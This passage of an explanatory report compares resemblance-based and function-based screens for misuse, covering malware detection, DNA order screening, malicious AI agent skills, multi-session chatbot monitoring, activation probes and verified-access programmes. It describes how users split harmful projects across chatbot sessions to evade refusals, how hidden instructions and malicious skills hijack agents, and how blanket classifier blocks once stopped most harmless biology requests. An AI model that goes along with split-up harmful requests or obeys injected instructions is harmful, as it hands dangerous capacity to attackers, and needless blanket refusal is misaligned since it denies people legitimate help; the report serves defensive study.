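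Chan and colleagues also suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers. Experts are more likely to gain speed than new abilities. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only giving advice, let more people use specialised design tools and let experts test many more designs than before. Researchers have very little evidence about experts in the laboratory. METR's account of the Active Site trial describes studies of experts as essential but much harder to run, partly because it is difficult to recruit teams and to define success in original research.

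The other factors in the formula can be just as uncertain. Anterola and colleagues could apply it to cybercrime, for example, where one estimate puts worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI increased the damage by 10%, it would add $10 billion to $100 billion a year. They also adjust for how a company releases a model, since one that anyone can download and modify may enable more harm than one behind the company's own controls. They chose many of the values themselves to illustrate the method, so their results are more a worked example than an estimate of the actual harm.

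For biology, they concluded that there was too little evidence to support any figure. Attacks are so rare that nobody has a reliable baseline for how often people attempt them or how likely they are to succeed. Without that baseline, nobody can use even a perfect measurement of uplift to estimate deaths or cost.

Some researchers fill the gap with expert judgment. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future version of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double. They evidently did not expect risk to rise in proportion to novices' laboratory success, which fits the formula because novices account for only part of the risk. Their estimates converged after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, but that does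 not make the estimates accurate. Before they knew the results of the 2025 trial, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of novices would complete the workflow without AI and 27% with it.

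## Can a screen test what something does rather than what it resembles?

An uplift trial takes months and needs human participants, so nobody can run one for every file, DNA order or conversation. Researchers and companies in at least four fields have instead tried to screen items by what they do, or would do if somebody used them.

| Item | A test of resemblance looks at | A test of function looks at |
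|---|---|---|
| Software | Features the file shares with known malware | What the program does when it runs |
| DNA orders | Similarity to listed pathogens and toxins | What the sequence would do in a living thing |
| Add-ons for AI agents | Wording of the instructions | Whether the add-on does what its description says |
| Chats | Wording of the requests | What the assistant's answers have supplied |

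### Malware

Antivirus products usually start with static methods, which examine a file without running it. These methods compare the file with signatures (patterns taken from known malware) or give features such as its headers and byte sequences to a classifier. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and records the files it opens, the processes it starts and the servers it contacts.

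Static methods have particular trouble with packing. A packer compresses or encrypts a program, which unpacks itself when it runs. Malware writers use packers to avoid detection, and legitimate companies use them to protect their code from copying. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) found that, among files from a security company's customers, about 75% of the malware was packed, as was up to half of the harmless software.

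They then packed 613 ordinary programs from a new copy of Windows 10 and submitted them to the antivirus scanners on VirusTotal. More than ten scanners flagged 564 of them, or 92%, although packing does not change what a program does. The six scanners that used machine learning on static features alone had all learned to treat packing as a sign of malice.

The researchers reproduced the same shortcut by training a classifier on harmless files packed with one group of packers and malicious files packed with another. It learned to label files by their packer. Training on harmless and malicious files from the same packers kept the error rates fairly low. But in the three cases they highlight where a packer was left out of the training data, the classifier wrongly flagged between 44% and 83% of the harmless files packed with it. When a packer encrypted programs completely, the classifier could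 not distinguish harmless from malicious ones at all, because nothing about their behaviour is visible until they run.

One might expect dynamic analysis to do much better, but a later comparison favoured static features. Dambra, Han and colleagues, in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (2023), trained classifiers on malware from 670 families and on harmless programs. They compared the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when both are perfect:

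F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier using static features scored 0.957, the one using observed behaviour scored 0.926, and one using both scored 0.948. Packing made no apparent difference to accuracy. The behavioural classifier did worse mainly because it missed more malware, and many programs had done too little in the sandbox to fill in the features it relied on. Even so, it caught every sample in 69% of the malware families, compared with 36% for the static classifier.

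The choice of files probably helped the static classifier. At least 20 antivirus engines already detected 93% of the malware, and the researchers excluded harmless files that more than three engines had flagged, to avoid borderline cases such as hacking and scanning tools. That left out many of the files whose appearance doesn't match their function, where a test of function should matter most.

Sandbox tests can also greatly overstate how much malware a detector will catch. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, studied programs that had run on real computers, including malware that had got past a security company's defences. Earlier research had reported that behavioural detectors caught about 95% of malware in sandbox tests while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless programs. At the same false positive rate, detectors trained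 in a sandbox caught only about 17% of malware on real computers. Training on records from real computers raised this to about 49%.

Some of the drop occurred because detectors in real use get harder files, since simpler methods have already dealt with the easy ones. Adjusting for this alone reduced recall in the sandbox from 95% to about 60%. Programs also behave differently on different machines. Some malware stops its harmful activity when it detects a sandbox, so the detectors learned to treat a very short record of activity as a sign of malware, which it wasn't on real computers. A classifier can therefore learn shortcuts from behaviour as well as from appearance.

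A third method is reverse engineering, which means taking a program apart to work out what each piece of its code does. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025) describes an AI agent that does this and records the evidence for each conclusion. On a public collection of Windows drivers, the agent flagged 83% of the malicious files and 2% of the harmless ones. On nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools could not classify, it flagged 26% of the malicious files and 4% of the harmless ones, so Youden's J fell from 0.81 to 0.22.

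Precision on the difficult files was still 89%, but only because so many of them were malicious. The published rates imply that more than half were. If one file in 100 had been malicious, the same recall and false positive rate would have given a precision of about 6%.

Knowing exactly what a program does may still not settle whether it is malicious. A program that permanently erases a disk could be an attack or a tool that a company uses before selling its old laptops. Microsoft acknowledges that no calculation can confirm that a program is malicious, and that legitimate programs also contain defences against reverse engineering.

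### DNA orders

Laboratories often order synthetic DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with those of listed pathogens and toxins. Similarity is a reasonable first test because similar genes often do similar things. But a dangerous bacterium shares many genes with harmless relatives, including genes for basic tasks such as copying its own DNA. An order for one of these shared genes can resemble a listed pathogen without increasing anyone's capacity to cause disease. A similarity screen can also miss a harmful sequence that does not closely resemble anything on its list.

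A screen that predicted function could ignore genes that dangerous organisms share with harmless ones, and flag those that contribute to disease or make a toxin. It would still flag some harmless customers, such as a laboratory that needs a toxin's gene to develop an antidote, even when it predicted the gene's function correctly. Some predictions would also be wrong, because biologists do not know what every gene does.

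US screening rules were due to take more account of what a sequence does. The US government page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from ASPR, says that researchers with federal life-science funding had to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes a plan to extend the framework to sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they did not come from a regulated organism or toxin. The change was due in October 2026, but an executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the framework.

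The replacement came on 5 November 2026. Under it, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and new benchtop synthesis machines from approved suppliers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*. The suppliers must verify customers' identities and screen orders of at least 50 base pairs (the unit of DNA length). The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend screening to customers without federal funding.

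A rule based on function is harder to enforce than one based on similarity. EBRC (2025), an engineering biology research group, told the government that it could assess suppliers' compliance only for parts of screening that are clearly defined and measurable. A regulator can check whether a supplier compared an order with a given database, but needs an agreed set of right answers to check whether the supplier predicted a gene's effects correctly. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends building on benchmarks from NIST, the US standards agency, and aligning the rules with international standards.

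Suppliers and regulators do not appear to have published false positive rates for DNA screening based on either resemblance or function. Without those rates, it is impossible to say how many harmless orders that are now stopped would be let through by a switch to testing function, or how many other harmless orders it would stop.

### Add-ons for AI agents

Users can give AI agents new abilities by installing "skills", which are packages of instructions and code. A skill may have access to a user's files, passwords and internet connection, so a malicious one can do a lot of damage.

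Wording is a poor guide to which skills are malicious. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined skills from 13 public sources and trained classifiers on the text of the skills' instructions. When the test skills came from the same sources as the training data, the best classifier wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless ones. On skills from sources it had not seen, it caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. The classifier had mostly learned to treat unfamiliar writing styles as malicious.

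Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, instead compared what each skill declares with what it does. They drew up a list of 29 capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network, and made two sets for each skill. The declared set came from the skill's description and the actual set from its code and instructions. There are two kinds of mismatch:

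undeclared capabilities = actual − declared

unused declarations = declared − actual

Suppose a calendar skill declares that it reads files and uses the network, but its code reads files and stored passwords. Reading passwords is an undeclared capability, and network access is an unused declaration. The researchers did not run any of the skills, so "actual" means what they could find by analysing the code and instructions. They could miss behaviour that appears only when a skill runs.

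Among 49,943 skills in a public registry called OpenClaw, 80% had at least one mismatch that the researchers could group with similar ones. They then classified 163,754 mismatches by likely cause and attributed 81.1% to developer oversight, such as poor documentation, and 18.9% to adversarial intent. The 81.1% includes 8,004 ambiguous cases. Without these, the split is 80.1% to 19.9%.

These percentages are estimates of intent based on signs in the skills. A set of rules and a language model assigned the causes, and the researchers did not check them against human judgments. Some of the differences between capabilities may also come from the rules, which were partly based on each capability's risk. Together, the rules and model attributed 10% of undeclared file access to adversarial intent, compared with 96% of undeclared instructions that could manipulate the agent.

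The researchers estimated that 8.8% of the skills were malicious, so if a screen flagged every skill with a mismatch, only about one in ten of those flagged would be malicious. A mismatch is more useful as a reason to ask the developer for an explanation, or in combination with other evidence.

It helped considerably when used in the second way. In a test with 906 skills, a language model that read only the skills caught 69% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the harmless ones. With the evidence about capabilities and a rule that automatically flagged high-risk evidence, the same model caught 93% and wrongly flagged 2.2%. But the researchers had generated 360 of the 404 malicious skills themselves. On the 44 real ones, the share caught rose from 32% to 64%, while the share of flags that were correct fell from 88% to 74%.

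The analysis also records what kind of data a skill sends, but not where it goes. A weather skill that sends a password to its own weather service therefore looks the same as one that sends it to a thief.

### Adding up what a chat user has obtained

A person can divide a harmful project among several conversations so that none looks dangerous. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested nine language models on two such projects. The models supplied at least half of what a project needed in 18.7% of attempts when the researchers asked for everything at once, and in 37.4% when they split the request across separate sessions. The effect varied a lot between models, and some showed almost none.

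Magnet, the detector they proposed in August 2026, keeps track of what each user has obtained. Experts first list the components that each type of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks which listed components they supplied. Magnet then combines the marks from all of a user's sessions:

user's inventory = session 1 ∪ session 2 ∪ session 3 ∪ …

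The symbol ∪ means that a component counts once, no matter how many sessions it appeared in. Magnet flags the user when the inventory contains a large enough share of the components for any one attack. In this invented example, an attack needs components A to E, and Magnet flags anyone who has at least 60% of them.

| Session | Components supplied | User's inventory | Share of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
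| 1 | A | A | 20% |
| 2 | None | A | 20% |
| 3 | A and C | A, C | 40% |
| 4 | D | A, C, D | 60%: flagged |

Magnet doesn't use the user's messages, so claiming to be a student or a novelist has no effect on it. Polite wording has no effect either, unless it gets the assistant to supply something it would otherwise have refused.

The researchers compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. The harmless ones included ordinary conversations and failed attacks, so a detector that responded only to bad intentions would have wrongly flagged some of them.

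| What the detector judges | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session singly | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| The user's inventory (Magnet) | About 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement over checking single sessions came from looking at a user's whole history. The second detector did that without keeping an inventory, and its F1 was only about two points below Magnet's. A handful of scenarios could account for that difference. Magnet had a clearer advantage when the researchers filled histories with repeated messages, because repeats add nothing to an inventory. With 25 copies of one session, Magnet's recall was 66%, compared with 43% for the second detector.

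The test covered only two harm domains, and Magnet can find only attacks whose components experts have listed. It also keeps a separate inventory for each account, so someone with several accounts would have several partial inventories. Isak and Dressman did not test Magnet against attackers who adapt to it.

An inventory also never shrinks, so a chemistry teacher or network defender who uses a chatbot every day for years may collect many components for unrelated, legitimate reasons. If half of the 336 scenarios were attacks, the published figures imply a false positive rate of about 3.6%. At that rate, on a platform where one user in 10,000 is dangerous, only about one in 480 flagged users would be dangerous. Magnet would also miss the contractor at the water plant, whose capacity does not come from the chatbot.

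The same idea has come up in DNA screening. The *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* asks suppliers to keep records of orders, partly because an order may raise no concern on its own.

### Harmful requests and harmful answers

Monitors seem to detect harmful requests more easily than harmful answers. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues built a probe called ICP that monitors a language model's internal activity as it processes text. They divided conversations about computer security into short passages and labelled each passage as harmful or harmless. They measured recall separately for users' requests and for the model's assistance, meaning its reasoning, actions and replies.

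| Monitor and setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmful assistance caught |
|---|---|---|
| ICP, strict | 71.4% | 62.3% |
| ICP, looser | 94.7% | 92.4% |
| Kimi K3, looser | 84.9% | 67.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, looser | 80.4% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, looser | 81.3% | 39.4% |

The researchers set the strict version to flag about 1% of harmless conversations in a calibration set, and the looser one to flag about 5%. For ICP, the difference between requests and assistance nearly disappears at the looser setting. The difference is much larger for the other three monitors, which are general-purpose language models that read the text. They had no special training for the task, so their results may underestimate what a well-trained text monitor could do.

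One likely reason for the difference is that a request often reveals its purpose, while the assistance may consist of commands that a legitimate administrator would also use. The labels also depend partly on purpose, because the researchers' policy counts a dual-use technique, such as scanning a network, as harmful only when somebody uses it for an offensive or malicious end. A monitor could therefore identify exactly what a command does and still get the label wrong. For such techniques, the study's "harmful assistance" label reflects both capacity and apparent intent.

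ICP also reacted to the surrounding conversation. At the looser setting, it flagged 21% of the passages labeled harmless in conversations that contained harm somewhere, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless conversations. The researchers looked at some of these passages and thought many were harmful, so part of the difference may come from mistakes by the language model that labeled them.

### What function tests cost

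Function tests usually take more computing time than resemblance tests. Dambra and colleagues ran each program for up to five minutes, and they cite industry figures of more than 400,000 new malicious programs a day in 2022. Running each of those for five minutes would keep about 1,400 virtual machines busy around the clock, not counting harmless files. Reverse engineering by hand takes even longer, and Microsoft's *Project Ire* calls it slow, expensive work for experts.

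Monitoring a language model's internal activity can take much less additional computation, because the model has already done most of what is needed. ICP reduced the model's output by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users when it shared the model's four processors. The reduction was 0.6% when ICP had a fifth processor to itself, but this required 25% more processors. Only someone with access to the model's internal activity can use this method, so it does not suit a business that rents a model from another company.

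Privacy is a larger problem for tests that follow people over time. Magnet's inventories would be lasting records of what each user had obtained. Reading only the assistant's outputs gives little protection, because an answer usually reveals the question. Isak and Dressman suggest linking the activity of people who use several accounts through payment details, devices or internet addresses, which would mean collecting even more data. In malware detection, Kaya and colleagues got their best results by training on records from customers' computers. DNA order records could reveal a company's unpublished research.

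Function tests can also miss harms that nobody has listed. Magnet depends on its experts' list of components, the analysis of skills depends on its 29 capabilities, and a functional DNA screen depends on what biologists know about disease and toxicity. Each compares an item with known harmful functions instead of known harmful examples. This works better when a familiar harm takes an unfamiliar form, but it may not help with a new kind of harm.

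A company can save money by running a function test only when a cheap resemblance test is inconclusive, as many antivirus products do. But the function test then cannot catch anything dangerous that the resemblance test has cleared.

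## Should a screen judge capacity alone?

A screen that measured capacity perfectly would still flag chemists, locksmiths and security engineers, who could do harm but almost never do. Suppose that in a city of a million adults, 10,000 have the skill and means to carry out some attack, 20 want to, and two people are in both groups.

| What a perfect screen detects | People flagged | Truly dangerous | Precision |
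|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 10,000 | 2 | 0.02% |
| Intent | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The capacity screen misses nobody and wrongly flags only about 1% of harmless adults, which gives it a J of 0.99. But everyone it wrongly flags is competent. If an employer used it only on the 10,000 competent people, it would flag them all and J would be zero. Intent looks like the better target here only because the imaginary intent screen detects it perfectly. Real screens must rely on signs of intent, which people can hide or fake.

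AI also makes skill less useful for identifying dangerous people. Anthropic points out that cheaper synthetic DNA and standard laboratory kits have made biological materials easier to get, and that AI models do the same for information and know-how. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with AI scored higher on virology questions than experts without it. Suppose chatbots raised the number of capable people in the city to 100,000, including eight of the 20 who want to attack. The danger would have quadrupled, but the capacity screen's precision would fall to 0.008%. Access has spread much less than skill, because a chatbot can't give anyone the keys to a water plant.

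There are at least four ways to respond to this objection. They give different results for three people who each ask a chatbot for working code that exploits a known flaw in a widely used remote-access program.

- The student who threatened the game developer has learned that its office uses the program. Living on another continent kept him from burning the office down, but it would not keep him out of its network. He did not mean the first threat, and nobody knows whether he would use the code.
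- The contractor who has decided to damage the water plant knows that the plant uses the program too.
- A woman who looks after the computers at a small clinic wants to know whether the flaw is serious enough to disconnect them tonight. She taught herself and has no security qualifications.

### Tracking capacity separately from intent

The best argument for ignoring what users say about their aims is that they can easily lie. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Legitimate research can also look dangerous. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A screen therefore can't reliably infer a user's purpose from the task or from the user's account of it.

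A company could therefore keep a separate record of what each user is able to do, as Magnet does for components that a chatbot has supplied, and leave it unchanged however polite or furious the user's wording is. The record need not count against anyone. It could just determine how closely someone looks at the other evidence, so that a mild complaint from a person with keys to a plant gets more attention than a rant from a person without them. Keeping capacity separate from intent also guards against the Dutch tax authority's mistake of treating the size of a debt as evidence of intent.

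Such a record would look the same for the student and the clinic worker, because neither has an exploit and both would have one afterwards. It would miss most of the contractor's capacity, as Magnet would, and could rank her below the clinic worker because the clinic worker asked more questions about security. It also can't determine what to do about a capable person, because that depends on the evidence of intent.

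### Reading intent from context

Others would still screen for intent but give the screen more information to judge it by. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this for AI agents that do a particular job for an organisation. A language model uses the organisation's policies, a description of the role and the agent's configuration to write an "intent profile". The profile lists the agent's mission, its permitted tasks and tools, the data it may use and what it must not do. A second model then compares each interaction with the profile. For example, analysing a hidden malicious instruction is normal work for a security agent but not for one that plans holidays.

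The researchers built 887 test interactions for 35 agents. Each was benign, out of scope, abusive (a deliberate attempt to use the agent for something else) or malicious (an explicit attack). The scores below are F1 scores.

| What the classifier received | Malicious or not | Average over the four classes |
|---|---|---|
| The interaction alone | 41% | 43% |
| The interaction and the original documents | 50% | 45% |
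| The interaction and the intent profile | 72% | 79% |

PIGuard, a specialised prompt-injection detector, scored 36.8% on the first measure. The documents alone helped little, even though the model wrote the profile from information in them.

The classifier with the profile found 41.6 percentage points more of the malicious interactions than the one with the original documents, but the latter had already labelled nearly all of these additional cases abusive. A company that blocks both malicious and abusive interactions would therefore gain little from the correction. The classifier with the profile was much better at recognising requests outside the agent's job, with an F1 of 76% compared with 8%. Language models wrote and checked the test interactions, which may be tidier than real ones. People who reviewed 100 of them agreed with 98 of the labels.

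Copty and colleagues also tested whether monitors could detect when an attack had changed what an agent did, using more than 10,000 recorded agent runs. The profile-based monitor ranked successful attacks above other runs more reliably than AlignmentCheck, another monitor, with an AUC of 0.949 against 0.909. At a fixed cut-off, though, AlignmentCheck had the higher F1, at 93.5% against 83.8%. All the attacks came from text that the agent read while working for an honest user, so the results don't cover users who mean harm themselves.

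More fundamentally, an intent profile describes the agent's purpose rather than the user's. If the contractor asks the water plant's maintenance agent how long alarm logs keep their entries, her question fits the agent's job. A request for exploit code would not, so she would take it to a general chatbot, whose purpose is so broad that few requests fall outside it. The clinic could set up a security agent with a profile that allows such code, but a criminal could write the same profile for his own agent, and the method would accept it because it assumes that the configuration is genuine.

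A company can also use context about the user. An account's history is harder to fake than a claim of authorisation, and in Campbell and colleagues' study such claims went with more refusals, not fewer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the Astra model refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, and that OpenAI monitors those users across conversations. OpenAI did not explain how it identifies these accounts. A method based on threats would probably flag the student, and one based on the number of questions about attacks could flag the clinic worker.

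### Checking who the user is

AI companies increasingly use verified access, which requires users to give evidence of their job instead of only stating it. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that OpenAI considers cyber tools inherently dual-use, so it believes access should depend on who is using them.

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests and can examine compiled software without its source code. Users who provide further evidence that they are defenders can request higher tiers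 of access, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

OpenAI was more cautious with Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In September OpenAI limited its advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, which OpenAI declined to name.

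At Anthropic, verification can change what one and the same model will do. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the two are a single model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1 is open only to members of trusted access programmes. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers for security work:

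| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | What applicants need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Proof of identity and a description of their security work |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Also evidence such as an accreditation or past test reports |
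| Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Also authority to test such systems, and an in-depth review involving the US government |

Every tier prohibits some things, including extortion, physical damage and any request with stated malicious intent. Fintable (2026) published an approval letter in which Anthropic said it would keep blocking ransomware development whatever a member's status. The letter also includes instructions for reporting a wrongly blocked request.

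Access to AI models for biology research depends more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health and supervised scientific education. A more specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The Decoder reported at the model's launch that organisations had to show a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse and limit access to approved users in secure settings. Anthropic offers more permissive biology safeguards under its Life Sciences Verification Program.

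Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards one morning and approved by the company within three hours. The newsletter suggests that published work tied to a named organisation may have made the difference, but it bases this on only an early group of applicants.

### Whom verification keeps out and lets in

Under Anthropic's rules, the clinic worker can apply for Defense Access as an individual if she has a paid plan, a government photo ID and a phone in case she is asked for a selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days, which is too late for the decision she has to make tonight, but if approved she would have access when the next flaw appears. An independent biologist can't apply to OpenAI's biology programme without an organisation.

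The requirements of the upper tiers are harder for small organisations to meet than for large ones. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access, but it must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide recent evidence of client work. It also needs background checks, company-controlled devices and controls on outgoing network traffic.

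Other organisations may fail for reasons they can't change. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company also considered the local legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel an organisation to share its access. It was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns about who might end up with the capacity are reasonable, but acting on them could exclude a hospital's honest security team because of its country.

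OpenAI covers the cost of GPT-Rosalind for verified academic, non-profit and government laboratories and small biotech firms working on biodefence, according to *OpenAI Opens Free Access to GPT-Rosalind Biodefense Model* (2026). This removes one obstacle for smaller laboratories, but they still have to qualify.

The student has a passport and could pay for a plan. Checking his passport wouldn't reveal his grudge, so he might get Defense Access by posing as someone who looks for software flaws. But he would have to give his real name first, which may put him off and would help the police if he went ahead. For people like him, verification works more as a deterrent than as a test of intent.

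The contractor is the hardest case because verification favours people with credentials like hers. A water utility is the kind of organisation Defense Access is meant for, and if the utility gives her an account, she will have more access than the student or an unverified clinic worker. Suppose verified users are one tenth as likely as others to mean harm, but those who do could cause 20 times as much damage with the same help. The expected harm per user would then be twice as high for verified users.

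OpenAI's biology terms address this danger by requiring organisations to have channels for reporting misconduct, regularly review who has access and name a person responsible for insider threats. Organisations must also report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. This division of work seems sensible, since colleagues are more likely than a chatbot company to notice a grievance. But it depends on the employer doing what it promised, and a small utility may not have the staff to do so.

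OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese application form for its cyber programme, says the company does not expect these checks to prevent all misuse, but that they should greatly reduce the risk when combined with other safeguards. Neither company appears to have published how many approved users later misused their access, so this claim can't be tested against a recall or false positive rate.

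Verification also makes approved accounts worth stealing, because whoever takes one over gets its privileges without passing any check. In 2025 Anthropic was already paying outside firms to watch black markets for leaked credentials. Its cyber programme now requires extra sign-in protection, and approved organisations must replace API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys and will require sign-in methods that resist fake login pages. Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use a stolen one, but an hour may be enough for a single exploit.

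The last drawback is the loss of privacy. Individuals hand over identity documents, and members generally have to let Anthropic retain data to look for misuse. The data may include details of unfixed flaws, which would be valuable to an attacker. Some organisations are exempt from retention, and Anthropic plans to let eligible ones keep the data in cloud storage they control, but an individual researcher is unlikely to have either option. Someone who investigates a government's spyware may also have good reasons not to give a company their passport, and their refusal would look the same as an attacker's.

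### What happens to everyone else's requests

Anthropic still lets people without verified access use its general models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts, and applicants it turns down can try again after seven days. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security.

When a classifier flags a sensitive biology request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to Opus 5 instead of refusing it. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less able to help somebody build a biological weapon. A harmless user flagged by mistake therefore gets a less capable answer instead of none. The switch also limits the damage when a malicious user has a convincing story, because the story doesn't change what Opus 5 is able to do.

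Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked in this way, including many that it thought were very likely harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which reduced these blocks by about 85% in its tests. Patients can now ask Fable 5 about laboratory results, and doctors can get more help with clinical questions. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but did not report what share of them it caught, so readers cannot tell how much the change reduced safety, if at all.

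Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The update helped laypeople and doctors but left out the specialists who could have done the most with the stronger model. Although the classifier assesses requests and not people, it again ends up flagging requests from competent people, because experts are the ones who ask for advanced help. Verified access is meant to restore that help to them.

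### Withholding some help from everyone

The simplest rule is to refuse the most dangerous help to everyone, including verified users. Anthropic does this with ransomware, and OpenAI's October 2026 limits on information about past mass attacks also apply regardless of why the user is asking. This rule requires no identity documents, and people gain no advantage by using a stolen account.

A ban on exploit code treats the three people alike. The student can't use the code on a whim, and the contractor gains nothing, though she can still enter the plant with her keys. The clinic worker loses a quick way to find out whether the flaw is serious. A ban on writing ransomware would hinder her work much less, because defenders mostly need to analyse and remove ransomware that criminals have already written.

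Whether a ban is worthwhile depends on both the harm and the benefit of an answer. On average, withholding it does more good than harm when:

share of malicious users × harm added by each > share of honest users × benefit to each

If one user in 100,000 is malicious and an answer is worth $50 to each honest user, the company should withhold the answer once the expected harm added by each malicious user exceeds about $5 million. If verification reduces the malicious share to one in a million, the threshold rises to about $50 million. These figures are invented, but they show why checking users can justify releasing most security help but not a usable design for a biological weapon. If an answer could add a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $100 billion, the expected harm would be $1 billion, far above either threshold. When the potential harm is that large, the company can decide based on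 what the answer would enable, without knowing much about the person asking.

The formula counts only the harm that the answer adds, which limits how long a ban stays useful. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its strongest model at the time to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, this was meant to give those organisations time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. By August the company was offering the model's successor to more defenders through its security product. A few months' delay can help a lot if defenders use it to repair software, but it helps less in biology, where there may be no equivalent of a patch.

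## How can one check whether a screen follows capacity?

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a screen responds to capacity or only to alarming wording, since the two often go together. A company has to test them separately, which it can do in seven steps:

1. Write down the harm and the capacity somebody would need to cause it.
2. Have experts label the capacity in each test case without seeing the screen's verdict.
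3. Build test cases in which appearance and capacity vary independently.
4. Measure how often the screen misses capable cases and how often it flags incapable ones.
5. Audit a random sample of the cases that the screen lets pass in real use.
6. Follow flagged cases to find out what they turned out to be.
7. Repeat the test once users have had time to adapt.

Several of these steps resemble how medical researchers check diagnostic tests. *STARD 2015* lists 30 items that every study of a test's accuracy should report. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, they include the test's intended use, the standard it was compared with, its cut-off and the uncertainty in the results. For AI tools that predict disease, *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* recommends using STARD with PROBAST+AI, a framework for finding bias in prediction models. Guidance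 on language models is less mature. When NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on a draft in early 2026, it wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

### Labelling capacity

The description of capacity should be specific enough for two experts to check it independently. For example, to damage the water plant from inside, someone would need access to the site, knowledge of the control system and time alone with it. The contractor has all three and the student has none. For a chatbot's answer, the description would list what the answer must contain to help anyone cause the harm.

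Experts who know that the screen flagged a case may look harder for danger in it, which would make the screen seem more accurate than it is. For this reason, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of studies evaluating the performance* of rapid tests for HIV and syphilis rated the risk of bias as unclear when a study did not state that the people who judged the true result were unaware of the rapid test's result. An alarming tone can also sway experts. One remedy is to give them a neutral summary of the relevant facts and have other people rate how alarming the original sounds.

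### A test with 400 cases

Suppose a company builds 400 test cases, 100 for each combination of capacity and appearance, and runs its screen on them.

| | Looks alarming | Looks plain | All |
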